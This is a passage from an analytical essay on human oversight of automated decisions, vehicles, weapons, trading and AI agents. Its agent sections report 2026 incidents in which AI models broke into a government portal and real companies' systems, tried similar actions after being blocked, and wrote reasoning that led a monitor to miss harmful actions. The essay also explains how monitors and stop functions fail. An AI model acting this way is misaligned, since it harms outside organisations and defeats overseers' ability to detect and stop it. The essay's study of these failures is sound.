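Yet even when the software most strongly recommended one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance. The conference paper on the experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, attributes this to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The professionals overrode the fair software partly to choose the kind of candidate they already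 preferred.

All this overriding did not produce better choices:

| Who chose | Bankers: average points repaid on a loan of 100 | Recruiters: average sums completed by the person hired |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals alone | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Professionals with the generic software | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| Generic software, if always followed | 119.8 | 64.8 |
| Professionals with the fair software | 107.2 | 59.9 |
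| Fair software, if always followed | 114.9 | 61.2 |

The bankers could have gained 10.7 points by following the generic software, but they gained 0.7. The 10.7 figure probably exaggerates the software's advantage, because the software had learned from the same 528 applicants they were judging, and the researchers did not test it on a separate group.

The professionals also saw only the facts that the software used. By the Dutch regulator's reasoning, they could hardly have provided meaningful intervention, because they had nothing to add. Some told interviewers that their strength was judging individual circumstances and soft qualities, which the experiment gave them little chance to do. The study is therefore good evidence about recruiters who see a short profile and a score, but much weaker evidence about recruiters who meet the candidate.

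### Trusting the machine too little and too much

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found a similar pattern in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better than either when people alone beat the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI alone beat the people. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI has since come to outperform people at many more tasks.

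Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult diagnostic cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4, then a leading AI model, scored a median of 76 per cent, against 74 per cent for doctors with only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points more than the doctors without it. The researchers wrote the instructions for the model when it worked alone, while the doctors had no special training in using it, so some of the gap may reflect skill with the tool.

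Reviewers can also trust a machine too much. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 to 45 per cent. The study shows that experts can abandon their own judgement when software contradicts it. It cannot show how often patients come to harm, because a real product would make far fewer errors.

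The radiologists had begun with a run of correct suggestions, while the recruiters and bankers never learned whether the software was right. This may explain why the radiologists trusted it too much and the others too little. The work needed to correct an error also affects how people review. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), by Jacob Beck and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 2,784 participants checked AI suggestions. They accepted more wrong suggestions if they had to correct the errors they flagged. Many offices create the same incentive by requiring a form to override an output that can be approved with one click.

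### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of the algorithms governments use. Some restrict decisions made without a human, some require that officials keep the discretion to overrule the software, and some call for "meaningful" oversight.

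Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, so the policies give a false sense of security. They also help agencies bring flawed systems into use. Suppose an agency wants software that predicts which families are committing benefit fraud, and critics show that it makes many mistakes. The agency can reply that an official will check every case. That promise makes the software look acceptable, although the official will probably miss most of the mistakes, and the agency can blame the official when one comes to light. Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all, give evidence that the planned oversight works, and let the public review its case.

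The harm an oversight rule does depends on what the agency would have done without it. The rule made things worse if the agency would otherwise have abandoned the software, but even a weak reviewer might have saved a few families if the alternative was using the software with no human review. The Amsterdam ruling also shows that courts can refuse to count a company's token review as human oversight, though the drivers won that ruling only after losing their accounts and their first case.

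### When review works

Defenders of human review can reply that reviewers often fail because of working conditions that employers can change. The best evidence comes from child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault gave some families the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans in the Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Staff had information independent of the score, including what the caller had told them. The study covers only one office and one tool, but it examined real decisions, made without any warning from an experimenter.

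Training can help if it includes failures by the system. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with a system that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the system fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though some still did not check enough. The study was small, but the training method is easy to copy.

Employers also influence what reviewers think their job is. In the Joint Research Centre's interviews, professionals tended to put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that organisations give reviewers data on their own performance and biases, monitor the joint decisions of people and software, and let reviewers justify their overrides. Beck's result suggests caution about the last proposal.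 If only overrides need a written reason, reviewers will have a motive to approve, so an employer should also require reasons for a random sample of approvals.

Green could accept most of this, since the proposed remedy allows human review that has been shown to work. The remaining disagreement is over who must show that the review works, and whether they must do so before the software affects anyone.

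### What an override rate can show

A company that wants to prove that its reviewers matter can easily count how often they change the software's output. The number is hard to interpret because it mixes good corrections with bad ones:

override rate = error rate × share of errors caught + (1 − error rate) × share of good outputs wrongly changed

Three invented offices, each with 1,000 decisions, show the difficulty:

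| Office | Software's errors | Errors caught | Good outputs wrongly changed | Override rate | Errors left after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate software, alert reviewers | 20 | 18 | 2 | 2% | 4 |
| Weak software, passive reviewers | 200 | 20 | 0 | 2% | 180 |
| Decent software, erratic reviewers | 100 | 45 | 405 | 45% | 460 |

An override rate of 2 per cent can therefore mean that the system is good or that the reviewers are passive. In this example, a rate of 45 per cent leaves more than four times as many errors as the software would have made alone, although it looks like vigorous oversight. The professionals in Italy and Germany rejected even the strongest recommendations about that often.

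A very low rate still has some value as evidence in court. In the SCHUFA case, the fact that banks almost always refused applicants with low scores helped to show that the score determined the outcome. It could not show whether the refusals were mistakes, but the court did not need to know that, because Article 22 concerns whether a human took the decision. The article can therefore apply to software that is nearly always right.

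Reviewers improve accuracy only if they correct more errors than they introduce. Suppose they catch half of the software's errors. If the software is wrong 20 per cent of the time, they reduce overall accuracy once they spoil more than one in eight of its correct outputs. If it is wrong 2 per cent of the time, the limit is about one in a hundred, and at 0.2 per cent it is about one in a thousand. As the software improves, reviewers who work just as well as before can therefore begin to add more errors than they remove. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, but preventing one wrongful dismissal may be worth several needless delays.

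An auditor can tell the first two offices apart by asking an independent expert to decide 100 of the approved cases again without seeing the software's output. The sample would probably contain no errors in the office with accurate software and about 18 in the office with weak software. This test works well for suspected fraud by drivers, where trip records and the driver's account can often settle what happened. It is much harder in recruitment, because nobody finds out how the rejected applicants would have done the job.

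## AI agents as a test of the duty to intervene and stop

The reviewers in those court cases and experiments had one output to judge at a time, such as a credit score or a mammogram. An AI agent takes a long series of actions towards a goal, so there may be no single decision to review.

Suppose a company asks an agent to cut its spending on office supplies. The agent reads two years of invoices, emails suppliers for quotes, cancels a contract and places new orders. Each email may look reasonable, but if the agent cancels the old contract before the new supplier confirms, the office runs out of paper. The mistake is in the order of the steps, so a manager who checked them one at a time could miss it. By the time the manager sees the result, the old supplier has received the cancellation, and switching off the agent will not restore the contract.

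An agent can also keep working overnight. In one of the Anthropic tests described below, a model took more than 2,000 actions in a single run. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each action would have needed over 17 hours to check them all.

### Which duties reach an agent

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires that people be able to stop a system, will apply to an agent only if its use is high-risk. From December 2027, it will normally cover an agent that screens job applicants, but usually not one that writes software or researches medical spending. Under Article 25, a company that uses a general-purpose agent for a high-risk purpose, such as ranking applicants, can unintentionally become its provider under the Act and take on the duty to build in oversight.

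The Act's chapter on general-purpose AI models covers the models that most agents run on. Providers must document their models, inform companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also test and secure them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to the authorities. The chapter does not require that anyone be able to watch or stop a particular agent, though a provider might add a stop function to reduce risk.

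The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. Testing in real-world conditions is not excluded, but that phrase describes planned trials and probably does not cover a test that reaches the real world by mistake. The main incidents of 2026 happened during internal training and testing, so Article 14 would probably not have applied to them even if it had been in force.

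### Singapore's approval checkpoints

Singapore launched its framework for AI agents in January 2026. The government's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), presents it as guidance, so a company that ignores it does not break the law. In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) states that continuous human oversight of everything agents do becomes impractical at scale. It advises organisations to restrict the tools and systems an agent can reach, and then to require human approval at significant checkpoints, such as irreversible actions. It also advises them to audit regularly whether the people who give these approvals are still effective.

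The framework describes four levels of human involvement:

| Arrangement | What the human does |
|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Approves every step |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps, such as writing to a database, and can pause the agent or take over at any time |
| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps or failures, such as deleting a database or paying more than a set amount |
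| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing, though someone may audit the work afterwards |

Article 14 lists what an overseer must be able to do, while the Singapore framework describes where in the work a person should act. An inspector can check the Singapore framework's approach more easily, by looking for the point at which the agent must wait. But its effectiveness depends largely on how the company sets that point. If an agent needs approval only for payments above $1,000, it can pay 40 invoices of $900 each, a total of $36,000, without approval unless the company also limits total spending.

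A checkpoint also works only if the agent stops there. One of the risks IMDA lists is that an agent acts without seeking the approval that company policy requires. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), an update of 20 May 2026 added practices and case studies on multi-agent systems, agents bought from other companies, and automation bias.

### How often people read what they approve

The most detailed figures on how people supervise agents are in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) by Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. The paper found that people gave Claude Code more freedom as they gained experience. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for beginners.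 A turn is the work the agent does between a user's message and its next stop.

Anthropic concluded that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch and intervene. The figures fit that explanation, but many interruptions had little to do with danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction, and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Watching was fairly easy at the time, because the median turn lasted only 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of turns had grown to more than 45 minutes by January 2026.

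Six months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97 per cent of the agent's requests for permission. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off. Yet when the agent presented a plan for the whole task, users rejected it 39 per cent of the time.

An approval rate of 97 per cent could mean that nearly all the commands were safe or that users had stopped reading them. To find out, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them the study's purpose. Once in each session, a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. Of the testers, 13.6 per cent refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 89 per cent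 of the same commands.

People caught fewer dangerous commands as the session went on, a decline that resembles what Mackworth found when people watched a dial for two hours. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk, and real users may do better. But low stakes do not easily explain the decline, since they were low from the start. Anthropic also published the results to justify making auto mode the default.

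Simon Willison, a programmer and outside commentator, accepts that constant requests wear people out. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) points out that auto mode still let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands, and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety results.

### The agent in the Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days later, after reviewing billions of training and test runs. It waited until 10 September to email Services Australia, the agency responsible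 for Medicare, and used an address meant for tip-offs from the public.

Agency staff saw the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

The agent entered the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. in eastern Australia. It was late morning the previous day in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based, so staff there could have stopped the agent during ordinary working hours. A stop button would have helped if someone had been watching or an alarm had gone off, but OpenAI discovered the breach only in its later review. Services Australia could have taken the portal offline, but it apparently did not know about the breach until it read the email.

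By August there was nothing left to stop, but the agency still needed to know about the weakness so that it could fix it before anyone else used it. It lost another 29 days because OpenAI did not write sooner. Australia's prime minister said disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the unauthorised access and its response. Its chief strategy officer told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had introduced new measures (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

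### Anthropic's models outside their test environment

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed a separate incident, in which its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company began the review on 23 July, found three incidents the next day, the earliest from April, and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it could reach had not noticed the incidents. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January.

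In each test, a model had to find a hidden piece of information by breaking into a practice target. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open, and the models entered real companies' systems. The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, according to a later assessment by Anthropic.

That is far longer than the seconds available to a driver or a Patriot crew. Anthropic and the partner that built the tests could both have intervened, but neither knew the connection existed. Anthropic acknowledged that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. A stop function would then have limited the damage but not undone all of it. Claude Mythos 5 put harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems ran it before the repository's own security removed it within an hour. Stopping the model at that point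 would not have cleaned those systems.

In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to use a stop function itself. It had accidentally made its practice target unreachable, so it issued a command to abort the task, which failed because of another configuration mistake. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, but also went on to break into an outside party's systems. The run ended only when the model used up its text allowance. A working abort command would probably have prevented the break-in, even with no one watching the run.

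Another model stopped by itself after recognising that its target was real. When Anthropic reran it repeatedly from that point, it stopped in only about one run in twenty, so an operator could not have relied on it to stop.

### Too slow, unaware or unable to enforce the limit

A human overseer can fail because they are too slow, do not know that anything is wrong, or set a limit that the system does not keep to. Slowing the machine or fixing a limit in advance can help an overseer who is too slow. The 54 days at OpenAI and the ten-hour runs at Anthropic show that an overseer who is unaware of a problem needs an alarm, because neither extra time nor a better stop button will help them.

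The escape that led to the Hugging Face incident is the clearest case of a system exceeding its limit, because the models used a previously unknown flaw to leave an environment that OpenAI had isolated. The Anthropic incidents are less clear, because the models were incorrectly told that they had no internet access, and their instructions did not forbid them to use it or list the systems they had to leave alone.

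Anthropic replayed parts of the run in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company. The model acted against the company's system in about 69 per cent of the replays. When researchers added a notice that access was not permitted, the share fell to about 23 per cent, and most of the remaining activity was reading. A forceful note from the operator reduced the share to zero, so a clear prohibition worked for this model at least. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now asks outside testers to write such limits as instructions instead of as descriptions of the environment.

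The results for Mythos 5 are more worrying. In a small number of replays, it often responded to a blocked action by trying a similar one. In a simulated exercise that it could solve only by going outside the permitted area, it took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 and 33 per cent for two newer models. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these figures do not measure how often it occurs in ordinary use.

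A duty to provide a stop function, like the one in Article 14, assumes that the system halts when someone uses it. That assumption is reasonable for a port crane, because cutting the power stops the motor whatever the software does. But an AI agent may receive a stop command as just another message. It may also have started other agents, or scheduled work on computers that the command does not reach. If the command has no effect, the overseer cannot prevent the harm even with unlimited time.

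The overseer may also fail to press the stop button if the agent's account of its actions is misleading. Anthropic ran one of its automated monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning described the environment as simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. A person who read the model's explanation could make the same mistake.

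None of these incidents shows a model resisting a person's order to stop, because nobody gave one. Anthropic also found no attempt by its models to conceal their actions or evade oversight. But a drafter should not rely on the agent's cooperation. A safer rule would require a stop that works from outside the agent, such as by cancelling its passwords and cutting its network connection. An inspector could test this by pressing the stop button mid-task and checking whether everything the agent had started also stopped.

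### Control through permissions, logs and monitors

People can also control agents without reviewing each step. Anthropic argues that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters". A finance director, for example, controls spending by setting budgets, reading audits and keeping the power to block a payment, without approving every purchase. The data on Claude Code support the comparison, since users rejected plans far more often than single commands, perhaps because plans were more worth judging.

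Permissions can keep an agent away from systems it does not need, and an automated monitor can check the actions it is still able to take. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade the monitor to approve something dangerous. When the monitor blocks an action, the agent can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to decide. For its riskier tests, Anthropic has since added a monitor that blocks an escape attempt before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

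These monitors are far more attentive than tired users, but they also miss things. In the earlier evaluation, auto mode let through 17 per cent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Because the sample was so small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic warns that auto mode does not replace careful human review where the stakes are high. In the company's test on the records of the incidents, auto mode would have blocked 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 per cent of the third model's, because that run looked too much like an ordinary exercise.

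Logs help people keep control only if someone reads them in time. Anthropic had records of all four incidents while the attacks were under way, but usually reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Reading all 141,006 runs for ten minutes each would take one person about 12 years of full-time work, so software has to do most of the reading. The company's first automated search missed the set of runs that contained the January incident. In a separate review of its training environments, Anthropic also found that staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms.

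The case for control at a higher level is strong for routine commands, because human approval of them was already close to a formality. Control then belongs to whoever sets the permissions, decides what the monitor blocks and answers its alerts. A company that does this well can control its own agents better than a user who clicks "approve" a hundred times a day. But the owner of a system that an agent enters from outside does none of these things. Services Australia could not set the OpenAI agent's permissions, read its log or receive the monitor's alerts, and it learned of the breach through an inbox that its staff checked once a day.

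## What the definitions share and which withstand speed and independence

A company that runs AI agents controls them mainly through limits it sets before the work begins. The laws on vehicles and weapons have also moved toward control through limits set in advance, though they started from very different ideas of control. The table groups the main texts by what they treat as control.

| Control defined as | Who controls? | What is controlled? | By what means? | In what time? | With what knowledge? | If the human does nothing? |
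|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant ability (original duties in the Geneva and Vienna Conventions) | Driver | The vehicle | Not specified | At all times | Ability to drive | The driver breaches the duty |
| Attention (UN Regulations 79 and 171) | Driver | A car that helps to steer | Wheel, pedals, off switch | No figure for reacting | A view of the road | Warnings, then the system switches off (79) or the car stops (171) |
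| Readiness to take over (UN Regulation 157) | Fallback user | Driving after a transition demand | Wheel, pedals, off switch | Normally at least 10 seconds | The warning and a look at the road | The car stops |
| Approved compliance (Article 34bis, UN Regulation 185, GTR 26) | The system, under rules its manufacturer must meet | All real-time driving | Tests, safety case, monitoring after sale | Mostly before sale | Test results and incident reports | The system drives on or reaches a safe state |
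| Judgement about use (UN weapons report of 2026, US Directive 3000.09) | Commanders and operators | The use of force and its effects | Limits on targets, area and duration | Mostly before launch | The effects they can anticipate | The weapon continues within its limits |
| Designed-in oversight (EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26) | Staff the deployer appoints | The system's outputs | Disregard, reverse or stop | No figure | The system's limits and the meaning of its output | The output usually takes effect |

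Article 22 of the GDPR and Britain's 2025 Act belong in the same group as the AI Act, but their test is narrower because it covers only whether a person genuinely took part in a decision. Unlike the other texts, the weapons report is not legally binding.

The texts are weakest on how much time people get to act. Only Regulation 157 guarantees a set number of seconds, and that guarantee lapses after a severe failure. Regulation 171 limits how long drivers may look away but does not guarantee them time to react.

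### What fails first

As automation improves, the person in control has less time for each decision and becomes responsible for more decisions. The system's reasoning also becomes harder to check, and people lose skills they no longer practise.

A definition that requires the driver to be able to control the car at all times fails when the system acts faster than the driver can respond, as the emergency braking example showed. The other pressures hardly matter here, because the driver has only one car to watch and may be highly skilled.

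A definition based on attention can fail even when there is plenty of time to act. The drivers who crashed in Victor's test-track experiments were looking at the obstacle but relied on the car to avoid it. A more reliable system encourages this reliance, so the definition becomes weaker as automation improves.

Requiring a person to be ready to take over works well for a motorway exit but badly for a sudden failure, which leaves too little time to respond. Even a skilled driver needs several seconds to understand the traffic. The problem grows as drivers lose skill, because a fallback user who rarely drives will have to take over in conditions the system could not handle, as the pilots of Flight 447 did.

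When a commander makes the judgement before launch, outdated information is a more immediate problem than speed, because checking a road reveals little about who will be on it six hours later. When software proposes the targets, as in the Iran war, the main difficulty is the number of decisions, and extra reviewers help only if they have independent information.

Designed-in oversight also tends to fail first when there are too many cases to review. A recruiter with 2,000 applications must read faster or read fewer. The next problem is reasoning that people cannot check, as when banks could not explain the SCHUFA score they relied on. People need less understanding to use a stop function, but the agent incidents of 2026 showed that it is useless if nobody realises there is something to stop.

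Approved compliance holds up best as systems become faster and more numerous, because it doesn't require a human to act at the time, and one approval can cover thousands of cars. It relies less on the driver's skill and more on the assessor's, so it fails when assessors don't know enough to judge a system. End-to-end AI models like those Japan warned about make that more likely.

### Earlier decisions and different ways to recover

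In each field, lawmakers have responded by relying less on control at the moment of action and more on limits set in advance, certification, and liability afterwards. Liability doesn't stop a machine while it is running, but it gives the people who set the limits a reason to set them well.

The fields differ in what can happen after control fails. A car can usually stop, although stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous. A weapon often has no comparable safe state, because a missile one second from its target cannot stop. The UN text allowed self-deactivation as an alternative to recall, which helps while a drone is still circling but not after it has struck.

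An office can reverse many of its decisions, so a human reviewer can have days or months instead of seconds. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes MIDAS, software that Michigan used to detect fraud in unemployment benefits. It sent questionnaires to mailboxes people often did not check, accused those who did not answer, and began to take their wages and tax refunds with no human involved. An audit later found that 93 per cent of its fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44 per cent where a human had reviewed the case, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways.

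Michigan reversed about 44,000 cases and refunded $21 million. Administrative errors like these are easier to repair than a mistaken military strike because money can be returned, but people had to manage without it in the meantime. A right to reversal protects them much better if the office must wait for the review before it takes anything.

### Trading faster than anyone can watch

Financial markets had to deal with fast, independent systems long before carmakers did. In algorithmic trading, a computer decides at least one feature of an order, such as its price, timing or size. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires firms that trade this way to limit the price, value and volume of their orders, and the number of messages they send. Their systems must apply these limits before an order reaches the market. Firms must also cap how many times a strategy can repeat.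 When a strategy reaches the cap, the system switches itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

The trader in charge and an independent risk team must both monitor the trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. The firm must also have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, though it cannot undo trades that have already gone through. Exchanges also limit how many orders each member sends per second, and can suspend a member or cancel its orders, according to rules reproduced by Better Regulation, a legal information service.

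According to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's financial markets regulator, a firm cannot escape the algorithmic trading rules by having a trader approve each order. Under the GDPR, by contrast, Article 22 does not apply to a decision that a person has genuinely reviewed. The trading rules therefore give firms no incentive to employ someone merely to click "approve". ESMA also notes that AI-based trading does not currently count as high-risk under the AI Act, so Article 14 of that Act does not add a duty of human oversight.

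### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a US broker, lost control of its order system. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the failure to a technician who had copied new software to only seven of eight servers. On the eighth, customers' orders activated old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The code kept sending orders to the market after it had filled the customers' orders. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

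Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Nobody acted on them, partly because Knight had not designed them as alerts. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up, but their monitoring tool did not display the limits, fell behind in heavy trading and could not block an order. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old code there too.

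The average speed of the trading shows how little a faster supervisor could have done:

4,000,000 trades ÷ 2,700 seconds ≈ 1,480 trades per second

An alert after five seconds would have come about 7,400 trades too late. If a supervisor had then needed one minute to understand the alert and press a kill switch, about 96,000 trades would have gone through. That would still have prevented most of the loss, but an automatic limit could have stopped the trading much sooner. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but had not linked it to anything that could stop the orders. The positions reached about $6.65 billion, growing by an average of roughly $2.5 million a second. At that rate, a working limit would have stopped the trading within about a second.

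Such a limit also withstands the other three pressures. It can check every order, and it does not lose skill through lack of practice. It would have worked without anyone understanding what the old code was doing, whereas Knight's staff kept the system connected while they looked for an explanation.

A US rule had required automatic limits of this kind since 2011. The rule placed control at the right level, but Knight had not built the limits. In its compliance review, Knight concluded that it met the rule without considering what would happen if its order system malfunctioned. The chief executive then signed a certificate, which the SEC found defective, stating only that Knight had "processes" to comply.

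### How limits fail

Limits can also be missing, too generous or easy to dismiss. On 2 May 2022 a trader at a London-based subsidiary of Citigroup meant to sell shares worth $58 million, but typed the amount into the field for the number of units, creating a $444 billion order. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) issued by the Prudential Regulation Authority, a British financial regulator, the system issued 711 warnings in a single window that showed 18 at a time. Only 65 of them were hard blocks. The system allowed the trader to dismiss the rest without reading them all, and the trader did so.

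The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), from Britain's other main financial regulator, reports that the automatic controls still blocked or suspended orders worth about $418 billion, or 94 per cent of the total. Of the remainder, the system sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order, 14 minutes after placing it. Citigroup's subsidiary lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

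The trader's desk had no hard limit on the total value of an order, although the corresponding desk in New York had had one since 2013. The limit for each stock was $2 billion, which the firm later cut to $250 million. The firm had also relaxed another control when markets became volatile at the start of the Covid pandemic, and did not check whether the new level was still effective. The human backup did little to help because one team's software filtered out nearly all the alerts the team should have seen, and another team, covering for colleagues on leave, did not respond to 284 more.

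ESMA now advises that a block does not count as hard if the trading desk can override it. It also advises firms to add up the small orders into which software divides a large one, because each could pass a limit that the whole would breach. Similarly, an agent can pay 40 small invoices without approval when their total would have required it. ESMA further advises firms to recalibrate their limits periodically and record how often each one triggers. Limits set in advance therefore still need people, but they can do this work when they have time to think.

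Trading is an easier case than most because a firm can count orders and money, and can usually stop trading without injuring anyone. But a commander can limit a weapon to five attacks without knowing whether the next vehicle is an ambulance, and an employer can cap the number of rejection letters sent each day without knowing whether any of them is unfair. The automatic switch-off after a set number of repetitions is probably the idea that transfers best to other fields. It resembles Norway's proposal for weapons and, in Baum and Laux's terms, makes the human a gate at the restart.

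### What the human is there to do

Even a well-placed human may fail if nobody has defined that person's job. Lawmakers often add a human because software handles unusual cases badly and people handle them well, and they expect to get the strengths of both. Crootof and colleagues call this mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". The result may instead be a slow process in which the human defers to the software anyway.

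The article identifies nine roles for humans in automated systems. A human may correct errors, keep things going when the system breaks down, give reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of the person it affects, or be accountable for it. A human may also slow the process down, help users deal with the system, or simply keep a job. The last role, which Crootof and colleagues suspect is very common, is to serve as proof that somebody has done something about the risk.

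These roles need different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who explains a decision only needs to understand it. A person whose function is to absorb liability needs no power. A fallback user in a car is there mainly for when the system fails, so a well-designed car gives enough warning and can stop safely. The employee who restarts a trading system is there to slow things down, so judging that person by speed would defeat the purpose.

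Crootof and colleagues read the 2021 draft of the AI Act as intended both to correct errors and to protect dignity. If they are right, a test with planted errors measures only part of what Article 14 is for, because a recruiter might catch every planted error and still never listen to an applicant.

The paper's main recommendation is to regulate the whole system of people, machines and organisation. US railway rules already do this in detail. Designers of systems that stop trains automatically must allow for operators' limited memory, give them adequate warning, and tell them what the system has done and why. Rules this detailed are expensive, and the paper acknowledges that they may be harder to justify where mistakes do not endanger lives.

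### Whether a human presence has value in itself

Some people want a human involved whether or not this improves the result. On this view, letting a computer alone decide about someone's job or freedom treats that person as an object. Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which a human's presence alone makes the decision more humane, from a weaker one, in which the human matters because they can listen, consider the circumstances or give reasons.

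Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (2026) reports that US unions regard laws requiring a human in the loop as vital protection against job losses. It also raises the question of how to make sure these laws serve the workers.

A human's presence alone can mislead the person it is meant to respect. A clerk who can only say that the computer won't allow something offers little dignity, and a friendly clerk may make an unfair system easier to accept. Tech Policy Press' *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* objects that the EU's right to human intervention comes with no guidance on how to judge the quality of the review. Regulators' guidelines and the Amsterdam ruling on Uber now provide some guidance, but it is based on what the reviewer could do, which supports only the weaker version.

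That version holds up against the objection, because a driver accused of fraud gains something from an interview with a person who can change the decision, even if the software was right. This matters more in sentencing a defendant, whose dignity is at stake, than in shooting down an incoming missile. Protecting jobs is also a legitimate aim, but lawmakers should state it openly. Otherwise they may defend a reviewer as a safeguard for patients even when the reviewer makes treatment worse.

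### Whether designers and institutions should hold control

The trading cases support the view that control is a matter of design. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) uses the term "human-in-command" for arrangements in which people determine a system's high-level functioning. Green proposes that public agencies justify an algorithm before they use it, which also places control in an institution.

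The Boeing 737 Max is a hard case for the position that control belongs to designers and certifiers, because a designer who deceives the certifier can disable all of that control at once. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing at first blamed the pilots, but investigators found a design flaw in the automated flight control system, according to Crootof and colleagues. Boeing had also misled the US aviation regulator about the system, so the pilots' training materials lacked adequate information about it.

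Defenders can point out that two pilots on board did not save the passengers either, because the same deception had left the pilots unprepared. They would propose a regulator with its own experts, its own tests and access to the company's data. That is a good reply, but it makes their position depend on institutions that are expensive and sometimes weak. Requiring an executive to sign for the controls adds little without such institutions, as Knight's certificate showed.

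### Whether results should replace control

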